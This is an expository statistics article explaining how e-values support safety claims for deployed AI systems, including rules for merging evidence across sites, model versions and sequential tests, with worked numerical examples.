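# Combining e-values across deployment sites, model versions and evidence sources

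## What is an e-value, and how does one support a safety claim?

An e-value is a number that measures evidence against a statistical hypothesis, with larger numbers meaning stronger evidence. Statisticians have used special cases for about a century in the form of likelihood ratios, which compare how probable two hypotheses make the same data. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, trace the name to a video call in 2020, when five researchers who had been working on the same idea under different names agreed on a common term. E-values are practical because they remain valid when testers watch results come in and stop when they like, and because testers can use simple rules to merge several of them into one.

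Both properties matter for AI safety because evidence arrives in pieces from deployments at many sites, successive model releases, benchmarks, adversarial tests and field records. A merged e-value can serve as evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

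### Null hypotheses, p-values and e-values

A null hypothesis is the statement that a tester gathers evidence against. In a drug trial, it is usually that the drug does nothing. For a safety claim, it is that the system is not safe enough, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims safety. If the claim is that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, the null hypothesis is that it fails in 1 in 1,000 uses or more. The error to guard against is rejecting this hypothesis when it is true, because that would pass an unsafe system as safe.

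The traditional measure of evidence is the p-value, a number computed from the data. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value has at most a 5% probability of being 0.05 or less, at most a 1% probability of being 0.01 or less, and so on for every level. Small p-values count against the null. An e-value is the observed value of a nonnegative statistic whose expected value (its average over many repetitions) is at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2020) explain in *E-values* that the definition of a p-value constrains probabilities, while that of an e-value constrains expectations.

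The constraint on the expected value is enough to limit false rejections. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and let a be the probability that the e-value is 20 or more. Those outcomes contribute at least 20 × a to the expected value, and the other outcomes can't reduce it because an e-value is never negative. The expected value is at most 1, so a is at most 1/20. A tester who rejects the null at 20 or above therefore makes a false rejection at most 5% of the time when the null is true. This is Markov's inequality, and it works for any threshold. For example, an e-value reaches 100 with probability at most 1/100 under the null.

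Therefore, 1 divided by an e-value is a valid p-value, but the reverse does not hold. To turn a p-value into an e-value, a tester needs a calibrator, a function that keeps the expected value at or below 1. This conversion weakens the evidence. For example, one calibrator that Ramdas and Wang list turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, while the reciprocal is 100.

### The e-value as money won

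*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. Ramdas and Wang describe the game with two players, Forecaster, who believes the null, and Skeptic, who doubts it. Skeptic offers to pay Forecaster one dollar now in return for E dollars once the data are in, where E is calculated from the data by a rule Skeptic wrote down beforehand. Forecaster can accept without expecting a loss if E is at most 1 on average under the null, which is the definition of an e-value. If E comes out at 20, Skeptic has turned one dollar into twenty on terms Forecaster considered fair. The chance of a return at least that large is at most one in twenty if the null is true, so the result is evidence against the null.

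The same picture shows why an e-value of 20 is stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.05. A bettor could be offered many contracts, each with a different r, that pay 1/r dollars if the p-value is r or less. The reciprocal of the p-value is the payoff of the best contract, picked after the result is known, but a real bettor has to choose a contract before seeing the result.

For this reason, Ramdas and Wang advise against carrying p-value thresholds directly over to e-values. They suggest the statistician Harold Jeffreys's verbal scale for likelihood ratios, on which a value above about 3.2 is "substantial" evidence, above 10 "strong" and above about 32 "very strong". A threshold of 20 is stricter than usual practice in most sciences, but it sets an explicit limit on the error rate, which the verbal scale does not.

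### Evidence that accumulates

Testers of deployed systems seldom fix a sample size in advance. They check the log as it grows, which makes a test based on ordinary p-values wrong more often than its stated error rate. Suppose the safety claim is that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, but it actually fails in exactly 1 in 1,000. A tester checks after 2,995 trials and passes the system if it has not failed. Otherwise, the tester continues to 4,742 trials and passes the system if it has failed only once. Either result gives a p-value just under 0.05, so each check on its own would wrongly pass the system at most 5% of the time. Together they wrongly pass it about 7.6% of the time, and more checks would raise that further. Ramdas and Wang warn that, with typical p-values, a tester who is free to continue indefinitely is bound to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

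*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves a related result for AI systems that generate candidate answers, check each with a verifier and release one when the check looks good enough. Releasing an answer the first time a step-by-step p-value drops below the threshold does not keep the error rate at the stated level.

An e-process solves this problem. It is a running e-value that stays valid at any stopping time, meaning any moment the tester chooses based on the data available so far. Ville's inequality states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches 20, however long the tester watches, is at most 1/20. To prove this from Markov's inequality, let the tester stop the first time the process reaches 20, or at some distant final trial if it never does. The value at that moment is an e-value, so it is 20 or more with probability at most 1/20,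 and it is 20 or more exactly when the process has reached 20 by the final trial. This bound holds however distant the final trial is, so it covers testing of any length. According to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Jean Ville, who published the result in 1939, called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one coin and tries to win the casino's whole capital will probably go broke first.

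An analyst with an e-process does not need to know why data collection stopped. Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin tosses with seven heads, the last five of them in a row. The p-value for a fair coin is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses, and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. The e-value is the same in both cases. This helps with field logs, which often come with no plan, but it does not correct for failures that someone has deleted from the log. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites the same robustness to unknown sampling schemes as a reason to use e-values in audits where earlier results influence the later tests.

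### Testing for fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 uses

Write t for the threshold rate, 1 in 1,000, and p for the system's true failure rate, which nobody knows. The null hypothesis is that p is at least t. The data are a stream: the sequence of outcomes from one site, one model version or one evidence source, each either clean or a failure. Skeptic bets that the true rate is some number q below t. The e-value starts at 1, and after every trial the tester multiplies it by

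- (1 − q)/(1 − t) if the trial was clean,
- q/t if it was a failure.

Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome at failure rate q divided by its probability at failure rate t. In betting terms, Forecaster prices a ticket that pays one dollar on a failure at t dollars, and a ticket that pays one dollar on a clean trial at 1 − t dollars. Before each trial, Skeptic spends a share q of its current money on failure tickets and the rest on clean-trial tickets.

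For this to be a fair bet against the *whole* null hypothesis, the expected factor must be at most 1 for every true rate at or above t. The expected factor is

p × q/t + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − t).

When p equals t, the two terms reduce to q and 1 − q, so the sum is exactly 1. As p rises above t, weight shifts from the clean factor (greater than 1) to the failure factor (less than 1), and the sum falls below 1. At a true rate of 2 in 1,000, with q at 1 in 10,000, the expected factor is about 0.9991, and after 3,000 trials Skeptic's dollar is worth 7 cents on average. If every trial has a failure probability of at least t under the null, regardless of earlier outcomes, the running product is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies to it.

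The number of trials this takes depends on q. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the e-value to 20 for a given number of failures along the way.

| Bet on the failure rate | Effect of a clean trial | Effect of a failure | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | × 1.00100 | × 0 | 2,995 | never | never | never |
| q = t/10 | × 1.00090 | × 0.1 | 3,327 | 5,884 | 8,441 | 10,998 |
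| q = t/2 | × 1.00050 | × 0.5 | 5,987 | 7,373 | 8,758 | 10,143 |

If no trial fails, the e-value grows fastest with q = 0. It is then the reciprocal of the p-value, so the same 2,995 clean trials give an e-value of 20 and a p-value of 0.05. But q = 0 stakes all of Skeptic's money on every trial being clean, so a single failure sends the e-value to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. Even a system that fails in 1 in 10,000 uses, ten times better than the claim requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

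Setting q at t/10 requires 332 more clean trials on a perfect record, about 11%, but a failure then only divides the e-value by ten. Making up for that failure still takes some 2,557 clean trials. With the more cautious bet of t/2, the e-value grows more slowly at first and overtakes the t/10 bet only at the third failure.

The right q is the tester's best guess at the true failure rate. Statisticians usually judge a bet by its growth rate, the expected logarithm of the e-value per observation when the null hypothesis is false. Among bets of this form, the growth rate is highest when q equals the true rate. If that rate is t/10 and the tester has guessed it correctly, the e-value reaches 20 after about 4,470 trials on average, allowing for occasional failures. A tester without a good guess can spread the starting money over several values of q, or revise q between trials based on earlier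 results. Setting q to the failure rate observed so far is risky, because that rate is zero until the first failure, and with q at zero a single failure reduces the e-value to zero permanently. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate slightly to keep it above zero.

### What an e-value of 20 does not mean

The odds that a system is safe depend partly on how plausible safety was before the test. An e-value contains no information about that, so an e-value of 20 does not mean the odds are 20 to 1 that the system is safe. A Bayes factor, which resembles an e-value and sometimes coincides with one, is a multiplier for prior odds. For example, if one of a hundred candidate systems fails at a rate of t/10 and the other 99 at exactly t, the odds of picking the good one at random are 1 to 99. If the system picked then reaches an e-value of 20 on the bet q = t/10, the odds that it is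 the good one become 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%.

A low e-value shows that a particular bet lost, not that the system is dangerous. With q = 0, a single bad trial is enough to lose the bet, even if the system is excellent.

The number also covers only those failures that testers recognise and count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that testers may be unable to anticipate or observe every kind of failure before release in chatbots and agents, which work over long sessions and call other tools. The paper uses related methods to put an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen so far. An e-value for the overall failure rate does not limit that probability.

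### Why pool

Most sites cannot supply three thousand clean trials, each with a reliable verdict, on their own. A clinic that has used a system 500 times without a failure has an e-value of 1.57 on the bet q = t/10, which is "barely worth mentioning" on Jeffreys's scale. Seven such clinics together have 3,500 clean trials, more than the 3,327 that one site would have needed. A new model release makes the shortage worse if the count must restart from zero. Medicine has a similar problem with small trials, and Ramdas and colleagues list "living meta-analysis", in which researchers update a pooled result whenever a new study arrives, among the applications that need these methods.

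Safety cases also draw on different kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists operational and field data as one family, alongside others such as empirical testing, expert judgement and formal methods. Pooling evidence takes some care even within one family. Multiplying the seven clinics' e-values gives about 23, while their average stays at 1.57, and which method is valid depends on how the clinics' results are related.

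## Which claim does a pooled e-value support?

The seven clinics' product of 23 is evidence that at least one clinic is safe, but it does not show that all seven are. Each clinic's e-value measures evidence against the hypothesis that this clinic is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000. A tester can combine these hypotheses in two ways. The intersection null is that every site is unsafe, so evidence against it supports the claim that at least one site is safe. The union null is that at least one site is unsafe, so evidence against it supports the claim that every site is safe, which is usually what an operator wants to know.

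Suppose five independent sites run the same system. Four have logged 1,500 trials each, the fifth has logged 100, and none has had a failure. The tester chose the bet q = 0 in advance, which gives the simplest arithmetic for a clean record. Each large site then has an e-value of 1/0.999^1500, or about 4.49, and the small site has 1.11. The average of the five is 3.81. The product is about 447, which is above the threshold of 100 for "decisive" evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

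### What a product or an average shows

If every site is unsafe, each site's e-value has an expected value of at most 1. The average of the e-values then also has an expected value of at most 1, as does their product if the sites are independent. Neither bound is guaranteed if even one site is safe, because a safe site's e-value can have an arbitrarily large expected value.

Suppose one site has 6,000 clean trials and the other four have not started. A site with no data keeps its starting e-value of 1, so the product of the five e-values is 405 and their average is 82. Both are strong evidence that at least one site is safe, but they contain no information about the four that have not started.

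The same thing can happen less visibly in the five-site fleet. Suppose the four large sites never fail, but the fifth fails in 1 in 100 uses, ten times the threshold rate. That site will still have no failures in 100 trials 37% of the time, and the product will then be 447. A tester who takes any product above 20 as proof that every site is safe would be wrong at least 37% of the time here, instead of the intended 5%.

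Researchers who compare models across benchmarks face the same limit. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that rejecting the intersection null shows only that one algorithm beats another on at least one dataset. In genetics, *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes meta-analysis, which tests whether an effect exists in at least one study, from replication, which requires several studies to detect it.

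The distinction disappears if all sites share a single failure rate. Then either all of them are safe or none is, so the two nulls coincide, and the product, 447, is evidence that the whole fleet is safe. Vovk and Wang describe this kind of merging as "multiple testing of a single hypothesis". But sites differ in their users, inputs and connected tools, so anyone who assumes a shared rate has to justify it. Multiplying the e-values does not test that assumption.

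### Raising an alarm

The intersection null is the right one for an alarm. The tester now wants to detect trouble, so the null for each site is that its failure rate is no higher than t, and the intersection null is that this holds at every site. Rejecting it shows that at least one site has a failure rate above t, which is a good reason to investigate.

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) study this case in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. In their example, a hospital uses one medical model on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and wants to know as soon as the model misbehaves on any of them. They test the null that the model works as intended on every stream, and they merge the evidence by taking the largest e-value (against a threshold multiplied by the number of streams), the average or the product. These rules differ in how quickly they detect a fault, but under all three,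 a rejection supports the claim that the model fails to work as intended on at least one stream.

For an alarm, the tester also has to bet differently, setting q above t so that failures raise the e-value and clean trials lower it. With q at ten times t, a failure multiplies the e-value by 10 and a clean trial multiplies it by 0.991. If the fifth site had failed three times in its 100 trials, its alarm value would be about 416. The other four sites, with 1,500 clean trials each, would have values close to zero. The average would be about 83, enough to raise the alarm. The product would be close to zero, because the clean sites' values would cancel out the faulty site's.

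A quiet alarm does not support a safety claim. A site with no trials never sets it off.

### Every site is safe

To claim that every site is safe, a tester needs evidence against the union null. The smallest of the site e-values provides it, and the proof is short. Suppose the union null is true. Then some site j is unsafe, although the tester does not know which one. Its e-value has an expected value of at most 1. The smallest e-value in the fleet can never be larger than site j's, so

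expected value of min(E₁, …, E_K) ≤ expected value of E_j ≤ 1.

The proof assumes nothing about how the sites are related, so the minimum is valid even if they share users or fail together. The threshold also stays at 20, with no correction for the number of sites. Vovk and Wang (2019) give the general form of the rule in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values*. They test every possible state of the world separately and measure the evidence for a claim by the smallest e-value among the states in which the claim is false.

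In the five-site fleet, the minimum e-value is 1.11 and the product is 447. The four large sites cannot offset the small one in the minimum, and their own e-values are also below 20. Raising the minimum to 20 takes 2,995 clean trials at each site, or 14,975 in total, whereas the product reaches 20 with 2,995 across the whole fleet.

The requirement is even harder to meet if the system occasionally fails. Suppose every site has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 uses and the tester bets q = t/10, so that each site needs 3,327 trials without a failure. The chance that all five sites achieve this is 19%. Usually at least one site has a failure and must keep testing to make up for it.

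If the tester only wants a yes-or-no decision at the 5% level, the sites do not all have to be at 20 at the same time. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe site's e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore record when each site first reaches 20 and make the claim once every site has done so. This test is valid, but the highest value a site has reached is not an e-value, so the tester should not merge it with other e-values.

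### At least r of K sites are safe

A claim such as "at least four of the five sites are safe" falls between "at least one site is safe" and "every site is safe". For K sites, the claim that at least r are safe is false when at least m = K − r + 1 of them are unsafe.

If the claim is false, the average e-value of any m unsafe sites has an expected value of at most 1, however the sites are related. The tester does not know which sites are unsafe, but the average of the m smallest e-values in the fleet is never larger than the average of any other m. It therefore also has an expected value of at most 1, so it is a valid e-value for the claim. It is the average of all the sites' e-values when r = 1 and the minimum when r = K.

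Statisticians call the null behind such a claim a partial conjunction hypothesis. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, credit Benjamini and Heller (2008) with a valid test that ignores the r − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. The r − 1 largest e-values are dropped for the same reason. They might all come from the only sites that are safe, so they cannot support a claim that at least r sites are safe.

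If the sites are independent, the product of the m smallest e-values is valid for the same reason that their average is. The table gives both for the five-site fleet.

| Claim | Smallest e-values used | Their average | Their product (independent sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one site is safe | 5 | 3.81 | 447 |
| At least two are safe | 4 | 3.64 | 99.7 |
| At least three are safe | 3 | 3.36 | 22.2 |
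| At least four are safe | 2 | 2.80 | 4.96 |
| All five are safe | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the sites are independent, the record supports the claim that at least three of the five are safe at a threshold of 20. Without independence, it supports none of the claims in the table at that threshold.

A tester who uses averages can look at every row and report the strongest claim whose average reaches 20. Suppose exactly two sites are safe. Then the claim of "at least three" and every stronger claim are false. Because the averages fall from row to row, a false claim can reach 20 only if "at least three" does, which happens with probability at most 5%. Products do not always fall from row to row when some e-values are below 1, so a tester who uses them should start from the top row and stop at the first claim that misses the threshold.

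The rule can be stricter than necessary. Dey and colleagues note that the expected value comes close to 1 only in the least favourable case, when exactly r − 1 of the nulls are false. If no site is safe, the average of the smallest values is typically well below 1. The resulting loss of power adds up when a tester checks thousands of claims at once, so Dey and colleagues designed e-Filter to recover some of it by first discarding the hopeless claims.

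In a simulation with five studies and 10,000 genetic variants, the claim for each variant was that at least two studies would confirm it. Three methods that assume independent studies exceeded the intended 20% rate of false discoveries once the studies were moderately to strongly correlated. E-Filter kept the rate within that limit and had nearly 20% more power than the standard cautious method. A safety team could face a similar problem if it checked thousands of failure types across the same few sites.

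### Naming the safe sites

The claim that at least three sites are safe does not identify which ones. Listing every site whose e-value is at least 20 limits the chance of wrongly listing any given unsafe site to 5%, but does not give the same limit for the list as a whole. If twenty independent sites are all unsafe and each has a 5% chance of reaching 20, the chance that at least one is listed is 64%.

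Closed testing solves this by asking more of each site. Before naming a site, the tester considers every group of sites that includes it and asks whether the whole group could be unsafe. The site's adjusted e-value is the smallest group average:

adjusted e-value of site k = the smallest average over all groups that contain k.

Vovk and Wang give this procedure, often called e-Holm because it resembles Sture Holm's method for p-values. It works because one of the groups consists of exactly the unsafe sites. The tester doesn't know which group that is, but its average has an expected value of at most 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. No unsafe site's adjusted e-value can exceed that average, so the chance that *any* of them reaches 20 is also at most 5%.

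Suppose three sites have e-values of 200, 30 and 0.5. The averages for groups that include the first site are 200 on its own, 115 with the second site, 100.25 with the third, and 76.8 with both, so the smallest is 76.8. For the second site, the smallest average is 15.25, from pairing it with the third. The third site stays at 0.5. At a threshold of 20, the tester can name only the first site, although the second had an e-value of 30 on its own. The tester can find each site's smallest average without listing every group, by adding the other sites one at a time, starting from the smallest e-value.

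If the sites are independent, the tester can multiply the e-values in each group instead of averaging them. The worst group for any site then consists of that site and every other site with an e-value below 1, so the three values become 100, 15 and 0.5. When no e-value is below 1, as in the five-site fleet, each site keeps its original e-value.

A site that the tester singled out before seeing any results needs no adjustment, because the adjustment corrects for using the results to choose which sites to name.

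### The average failure rate

An operator may care more about the share of all uses that fail across the fleet than about individual sites. The null is then that the exposure-weighted average failure rate is at least t, where each site's weight is its share of the trials. A product of site e-values is also valid against this null if the trials are independent, the tester fixes the number of trials at each site in advance, and every site uses the same bet q.

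Let f(p) be the expected factor from a single trial at a site with failure rate p. As with a single stream, f(p) equals 1 when p equals t and falls in a straight line as p rises. If there are N independent trials, the expected value of the product of their factors is the product of N values of f, one per trial. The product of N non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power N (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). Because f is a straight line, the average of these values is f(p̄), where p̄ is the exposure-weighted average failure rate. The expected value of the product is therefore at most f(p̄)^N, which is at most 1 whenever p̄ is at least t.

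So the product of 447 is strong evidence that the fleet's average failure rate, weighted by each site's number of trials, is below 1 in 1,000, even if the sites have different rates. But the fifth site supplied only 100 of the 6,100 trials, so its weight is 1.6%. If it failed in 6 of every 100 uses and the other four sites never failed, the average would be 0.98 in 1,000 and the claim would still be true.

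The condition on sample sizes matters equally. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 trials at site A and 3,000 at site B. Site A never fails and site B fails in 2 of every 1,000 uses, so the equal-mix average is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the null is true. With q = 0, the expected value of the product after all 6,000 trials is about 0.997, as the proof requires. But if site A runs first, the e-value is certain to reach 20 after 2,995 trials, before any trials at site B. A tester who stops there and claims that the equal-mix average is below 1 in 1,000 will always be wrong.

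Interleaving the sites fixes this if the tester runs trials in pairs, one at A and one at B, and stops only after a complete pair. By the same inequality, the expected factor from each pair is at most f(p̄)², so the e-value is an e-process when counted in pairs. In the example, it can reach 20 only if site B has 1,498 clean trials in a row, which has a probability of just under 5%.

The tester can also pick the site at random before each trial, with equal probabilities. Each trial then fails with probability p̄, as if all the trials came from a single stream, and the tester can stop after any trial.

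### Choosing the mix of sites

A site's share of the test cases often differs from its share of future uses. If the five sites will each handle a fifth of future uses, a failure rate of 6 in 100 at the fifth site makes the average 12 in 1,000, twelve times the threshold. The product of 447 is not evidence against this, because it concerns an average in which the fifth site has very little weight.

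*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target mix, which defines the claim, from the sampling plan, which determines where the data come from. If the tester can sample directly from the target mix, one pooled stream is enough. If not, but the sites are drawn at random with known probabilities, the tester can weight each outcome by its site's share of the target mix divided by that site's probability of selection. The average of the weighted outcomes then matches the target average.

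Reweighting requires many more trials when the tester rarely samples a site that has a large share of the target mix. Suppose the tester wants an equal mix but draws the fifth site only 1.6% of the time, in line with its share of the fleet's trials. A failure there has to count as 12.2 failures. A simple e-value for reweighted outcomes multiplies by 1 + λ(t − W) after each trial, where W is the reweighted outcome and λ is the size of the bet. λ can be no more than about 1/12.2, because otherwise the e-value could become negative when W is 12.2. With that limit, the e-value needs about 36,500 clean trials to reach 20, compared with 2,995 if the tester sampled from the target mix.

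In a deployment log, users usually decide where the trials happen, and nobody knows the selection probabilities. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*, offer a method that does not need these probabilities. It keeps a separate stream for each site, and the tester can choose the next site based on earlier results.

To test the claim that the equal-mix average failure rate of five sites is below t, the method combines the product with the minimum. If the claim is false, the five failure rates add up to at least 5t. That total can be divided among the sites in many ways, such as t at each site or all 5t at one. For each division, the tester multiplies site e-values against the null that every site's rate is at least its assigned share. The smallest of these products is the evidence for the claim. It is valid because, if the claim is false, the true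 rates match or exceed the shares in at least one division. The product for that division is then valid, and the smallest product cannot be larger.

For the five-site fleet, the hardest division to rule out assigns the whole 5 in 1,000 to the fifth site and nothing to the others. The 6,000 clean trials at the large sites are no evidence against it, because every rate is at least zero. The e-value for the equal mix therefore comes only from the fifth site's 100 clean trials, which give 1/0.995^100, or 1.65. The same record gives 447 for the average as tested. The equal-mix value would reach 20 if the fifth site continued to 598 clean trials. Reaching 20 for the claim that every site is safe would take 2,995 clean trials at the fifth site and nearly 1,500 additional clean trials at each of the others.

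The method is also correct when site A runs first and site B has no data. The hardest division then assigns the whole burden to site B, so the e-value stays at 1.

A more obvious approach is to calculate an upper limit for each site's failure rate and then average the limits. Spertus and colleagues found that this usually takes larger samples, even when they favoured it by skipping the correction for calculating several limits at once. It needs more data because it allows every site's failure rate to be at its upper limit at the same time. In the five-site fleet, splitting a 5% error equally among the limits gives an upper limit of 11.5 in 1,000 for the equal-mix average, while testing the divisions directly gives 5.9 in 1,000.

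Spertus and colleagues show, however, that a tester who makes the same fixed bets for every division, and visits the sites in strict rotation, may never reach a conclusion even when the claim is true. For a division that assigns the whole burden to one site, bets at the other sites steadily lose money and can cancel out the gains. Adapting the bets to each division avoids this. In simulated election audits with two groups of ballots, a version with a single set of bets for all divisions always hit the cap of 400 ballots, while one that adapted them across 100 ranges of divisions needed 57 on average.

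Operators may not know the future mix either. Hait handles this by defining a set of plausible mixes and requiring the claim to hold for all of them. An average over sites is most extreme at the corners of such a set, so the tester needs to check only the corner mixes and take the smallest e-value, without correcting for the number of corners. If the set includes every possible mix, the corners are the mixes in which all use happens at one site. The claim is then that every site is safe, and its e-value is again the smallest of the site e-values.

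Hait also measured how much more data it takes to keep a separate guarantee for every group instead of one for the average. Hait used published results for two older open language models on a benchmark with 57 subjects, and counted the paired comparisons needed to establish which model was better on average. A single pooled analysis needed a median of 305. Keeping simultaneous limits for all 57 subjects and averaging them needed between 23,985 and 30,385, depending on the target mix, even with the best sampling plan for each mix.

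As Hait acknowledges, that gap overstates how much pooling helps a tester who wants only the average, because the comparison leaves out sharper methods such as the one by Spertus and colleagues. Guarding against an uncertain mix added far fewer comparisons. With one-sided tests and more frequent checks, a claim about a single mix took a median of 185 to 205 comparisons, and a claim that held for three mixes and every mix between them took 285. But neither pooled analysis shows how the models compare on any particular subject, so an operator who has to report on each site separately still needs the extra comparisons that separate guarantees require.

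## When can e-values be multiplied?

The product of 23 for the seven clinics and 447 for the five-site fleet relied on the sites being independent. But an operator often opens a second site because the first one went well, so the second result exists only because of the first. Multiplication is still valid under this dependence, as long as each new e-value is a fair bet given everything before it.

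### From independent to sequential e-values

When two quantities are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values. So if E₁ and E₂ are independent e-values and their null hypotheses are true,

expected value of E₁ × E₂ = (expected value of E₁) × (expected value of E₂) ≤ 1.

The product is never negative, so it is itself an e-value. The same argument covers any number of sites.

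Independence is more than the proof needs. It is enough for the e-values to be sequential, which means that each one has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given all the earlier ones. Take three sites and hold the results of the first two fixed. E₁ × E₂ is then an ordinary number, and multiplying it by E₃ cannot raise it on average, because E₃ averages at most 1 given those results. This is true whatever the first two results were. The same step then removes E₂:

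expected value of E₁E₂E₃ ≤ expected value of E₁E₂ ≤ expected value of E₁ ≤ 1.

Because no step raises the product on average under the null, the running product is an e-process indexed by site, and the tester can stop after any site. The null is still the intersection null, so a large product supports only the claim that at least one site is safe, unless the sites share a failure rate.

Ramdas and Wang add that the e-values need to be sequential in only one order. They also note that the e-values can instead be multiplied if the chance that all of them are low together is no greater than it would be under independence, whatever cutoff for "low" the tester chooses at each site. This can happen when sites draw test cases without replacement from one pool, so that an easy set of cases at one site leaves harder ones for the rest. Sites that tend to succeed or fail together may satisfy neither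 condition.

### What earlier results may decide

Suppose site A runs 2,000 trials without a failure, and the bet q = t/10 gives an e-value of 6.06. This result encourages the operator to open site B, with a plan to stop there when the product of the two sites' e-values reaches 20, or after 3,000 trials at most. With no failures at site B, the product reaches 20 after 1,327 trials there. If site A had had two failures, the operator would not have opened site B.

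The product of the two sites' e-values is valid because site B's e-value averages at most 1 under the null, whatever happened at site A. If site B never opens, its e-value is 1. The stopping rule at site B can also depend on site A's result, because site B's running e-value is an e-process.

Ramdas and Wang call this "optional continuation". Someone else can continue the series, and nobody has to plan it in advance. Different users can also apply different thresholds to the same running product. In their example, countries test a vaccine one after another. A wealthy country might launch a vaccination programme when the product reaches 20, while poorer countries might wait until it reaches 100 and then launch without a trial of their own.

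P-values do not allow this, for the same reason they do not allow repeated checks of a growing log. A tester might reject the null if the first study gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, and otherwise run a second study and combine the two p-values with Fisher's method, the standard rule for independent p-values. This procedure raises the error rate from 5% to about 7.6%.

Earlier results can also improve the bet. In *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, Vovk and Wang (2020) simulated 500 observations from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and tested the null that the mean is zero. Each bet used a guess at the true mean that was fixed in advance, picked at random, or updated from the observations so far. With enough data, updating the guess gave more power than fixing it at 0.1 or picking it at random. The e-values from updated guesses are sequential but not independent, because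 each bet depends on earlier data. A tester could likewise set q at site B from the failure rate at site A.

The condition must hold given all the information that shaped these decisions. If an operator reads site A's full log before designing the test at site B, site B's e-value must average at most 1 given that log, not just given site A's e-value. Statisticians call the record of what is known at each moment a filtration.

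Ramdas and Wang also require the tester to include every batch in the product once someone has decided to run it, however bad its result. The tester must choose both the e-value and how to merge it before seeing the batch.

### What a later e-value may not reuse

A tester can use earlier data to design a later e-value only if they calculate that e-value from new data. Data that also determined the bet, the null or the choice of system do not count as new.

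Suppose five sites run 3,000 trials each, and the tester afterwards sets q at each site to the failure rate observed there, or to t if the observed rate is higher. The fitted value can then never fall below 1. If the true failure rate at all five sites is exactly 1 in 1,000, each fitted value averages about 2.2 instead of 1, and their product reaches 20 about 23% of the time.

Choosing the null after seeing the data has a similar effect. Suppose five kinds of failure occur independently, each in exactly 1 in 1,000 uses. After 2,995 trials, the chance that at least one kind has not occurred is again about 23%. The tester can then pick such a kind and get an e-value of 20 on the bet q = 0.

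A developer can make the same mistake when selecting a model. Suppose ten candidate models each fail in exactly 1 in 1,000 uses, and the developer runs 500 trials on each and releases one that had no failures. At least one candidate has no failures 99.99% of the time, so the released model almost always has an e-value of 1.57 on the bet q = t/10. If the developer carries this e-value forward, the field trials need to multiply it by only 12.7 to reach 20, which can happen with probability up to 7.8% under the null. Repeating the selection for seven releases would give a product of 23 almost every time, even though none of the releases is safe.

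In each case, new trials solve the problem. The developer can use the 500 trials to choose a model and set the bet, then start the chosen model's e-value at 1 and compute it only from trials run after the choice.

### The full class of rules for sequential e-values

The plain product stakes all the money on every e-value, so a single zero wipes it out. A tester can instead stake a fraction b of the current money on the next e-value and keep the rest. Vovk and Wang study the rules of this form:

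merged e-value = (1 − b₁ + b₁E₁) × (1 − b₂ + b₂E₂) × … × (1 − b_K + b_K E_K).

The tester chooses each fraction b, between 0 and 1, using only the earlier e-values. Given those values, each factor averages at most (1 − b) + b = 1, so the step-by-step proof still applies. Setting every b to 1 gives the product, and setting one b to 0 leaves out that e-value. If b is one half, no single e-value can lose the tester more than half of the money held at that point.

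The average also belongs to this class. It corresponds to staking a fixed *amount*, 1/K of the starting money, on each of the K e-values, so the fraction of the current money staked changes as the money grows or shrinks. For e-values of 4, 0.5 and 6, the fractions are 1/3, 1/6 and 2/11, and the money goes from 1 to 2, then to 1.83 and finally to 3.5, which is the average.

The U-statistic rules lie between the average and the product. For a chosen group size n, the tester multiplies the e-values within every group of n and averages the products. In betting terms, the tester splits the starting money equally among the groups and bets each group's share in full on each of its members in turn. For groups of two and the same three e-values, the tester bets 2/3, 5/9 and then 9/13 of the total money held at each step. The table compares the rules on three sets of e-values.

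| Rule | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 0.5, 6 | 4, 0, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (groups of one) | 2 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Groups of two | 4 | 9.67 | 8 |
| Product (group of three) | 8 | 12 | 0 |

Another member of the class, suited to sites that open in waves, averages the e-values within each wave and multiplies the averages. If the first wave gives e-values of 4 and 0.5 and the second gives 6 and 3, the result is 2.25 × 4.5, or about 10.1.

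Because the fraction staked can depend on earlier results, a larger e-value sometimes leads to a smaller final result. Suppose a tester stakes everything until the money reaches 20 and nothing after that. E-values of 19 and then 10 give 190, while 20 and then 10 give only 20 because the tester stops betting after the first e-value.

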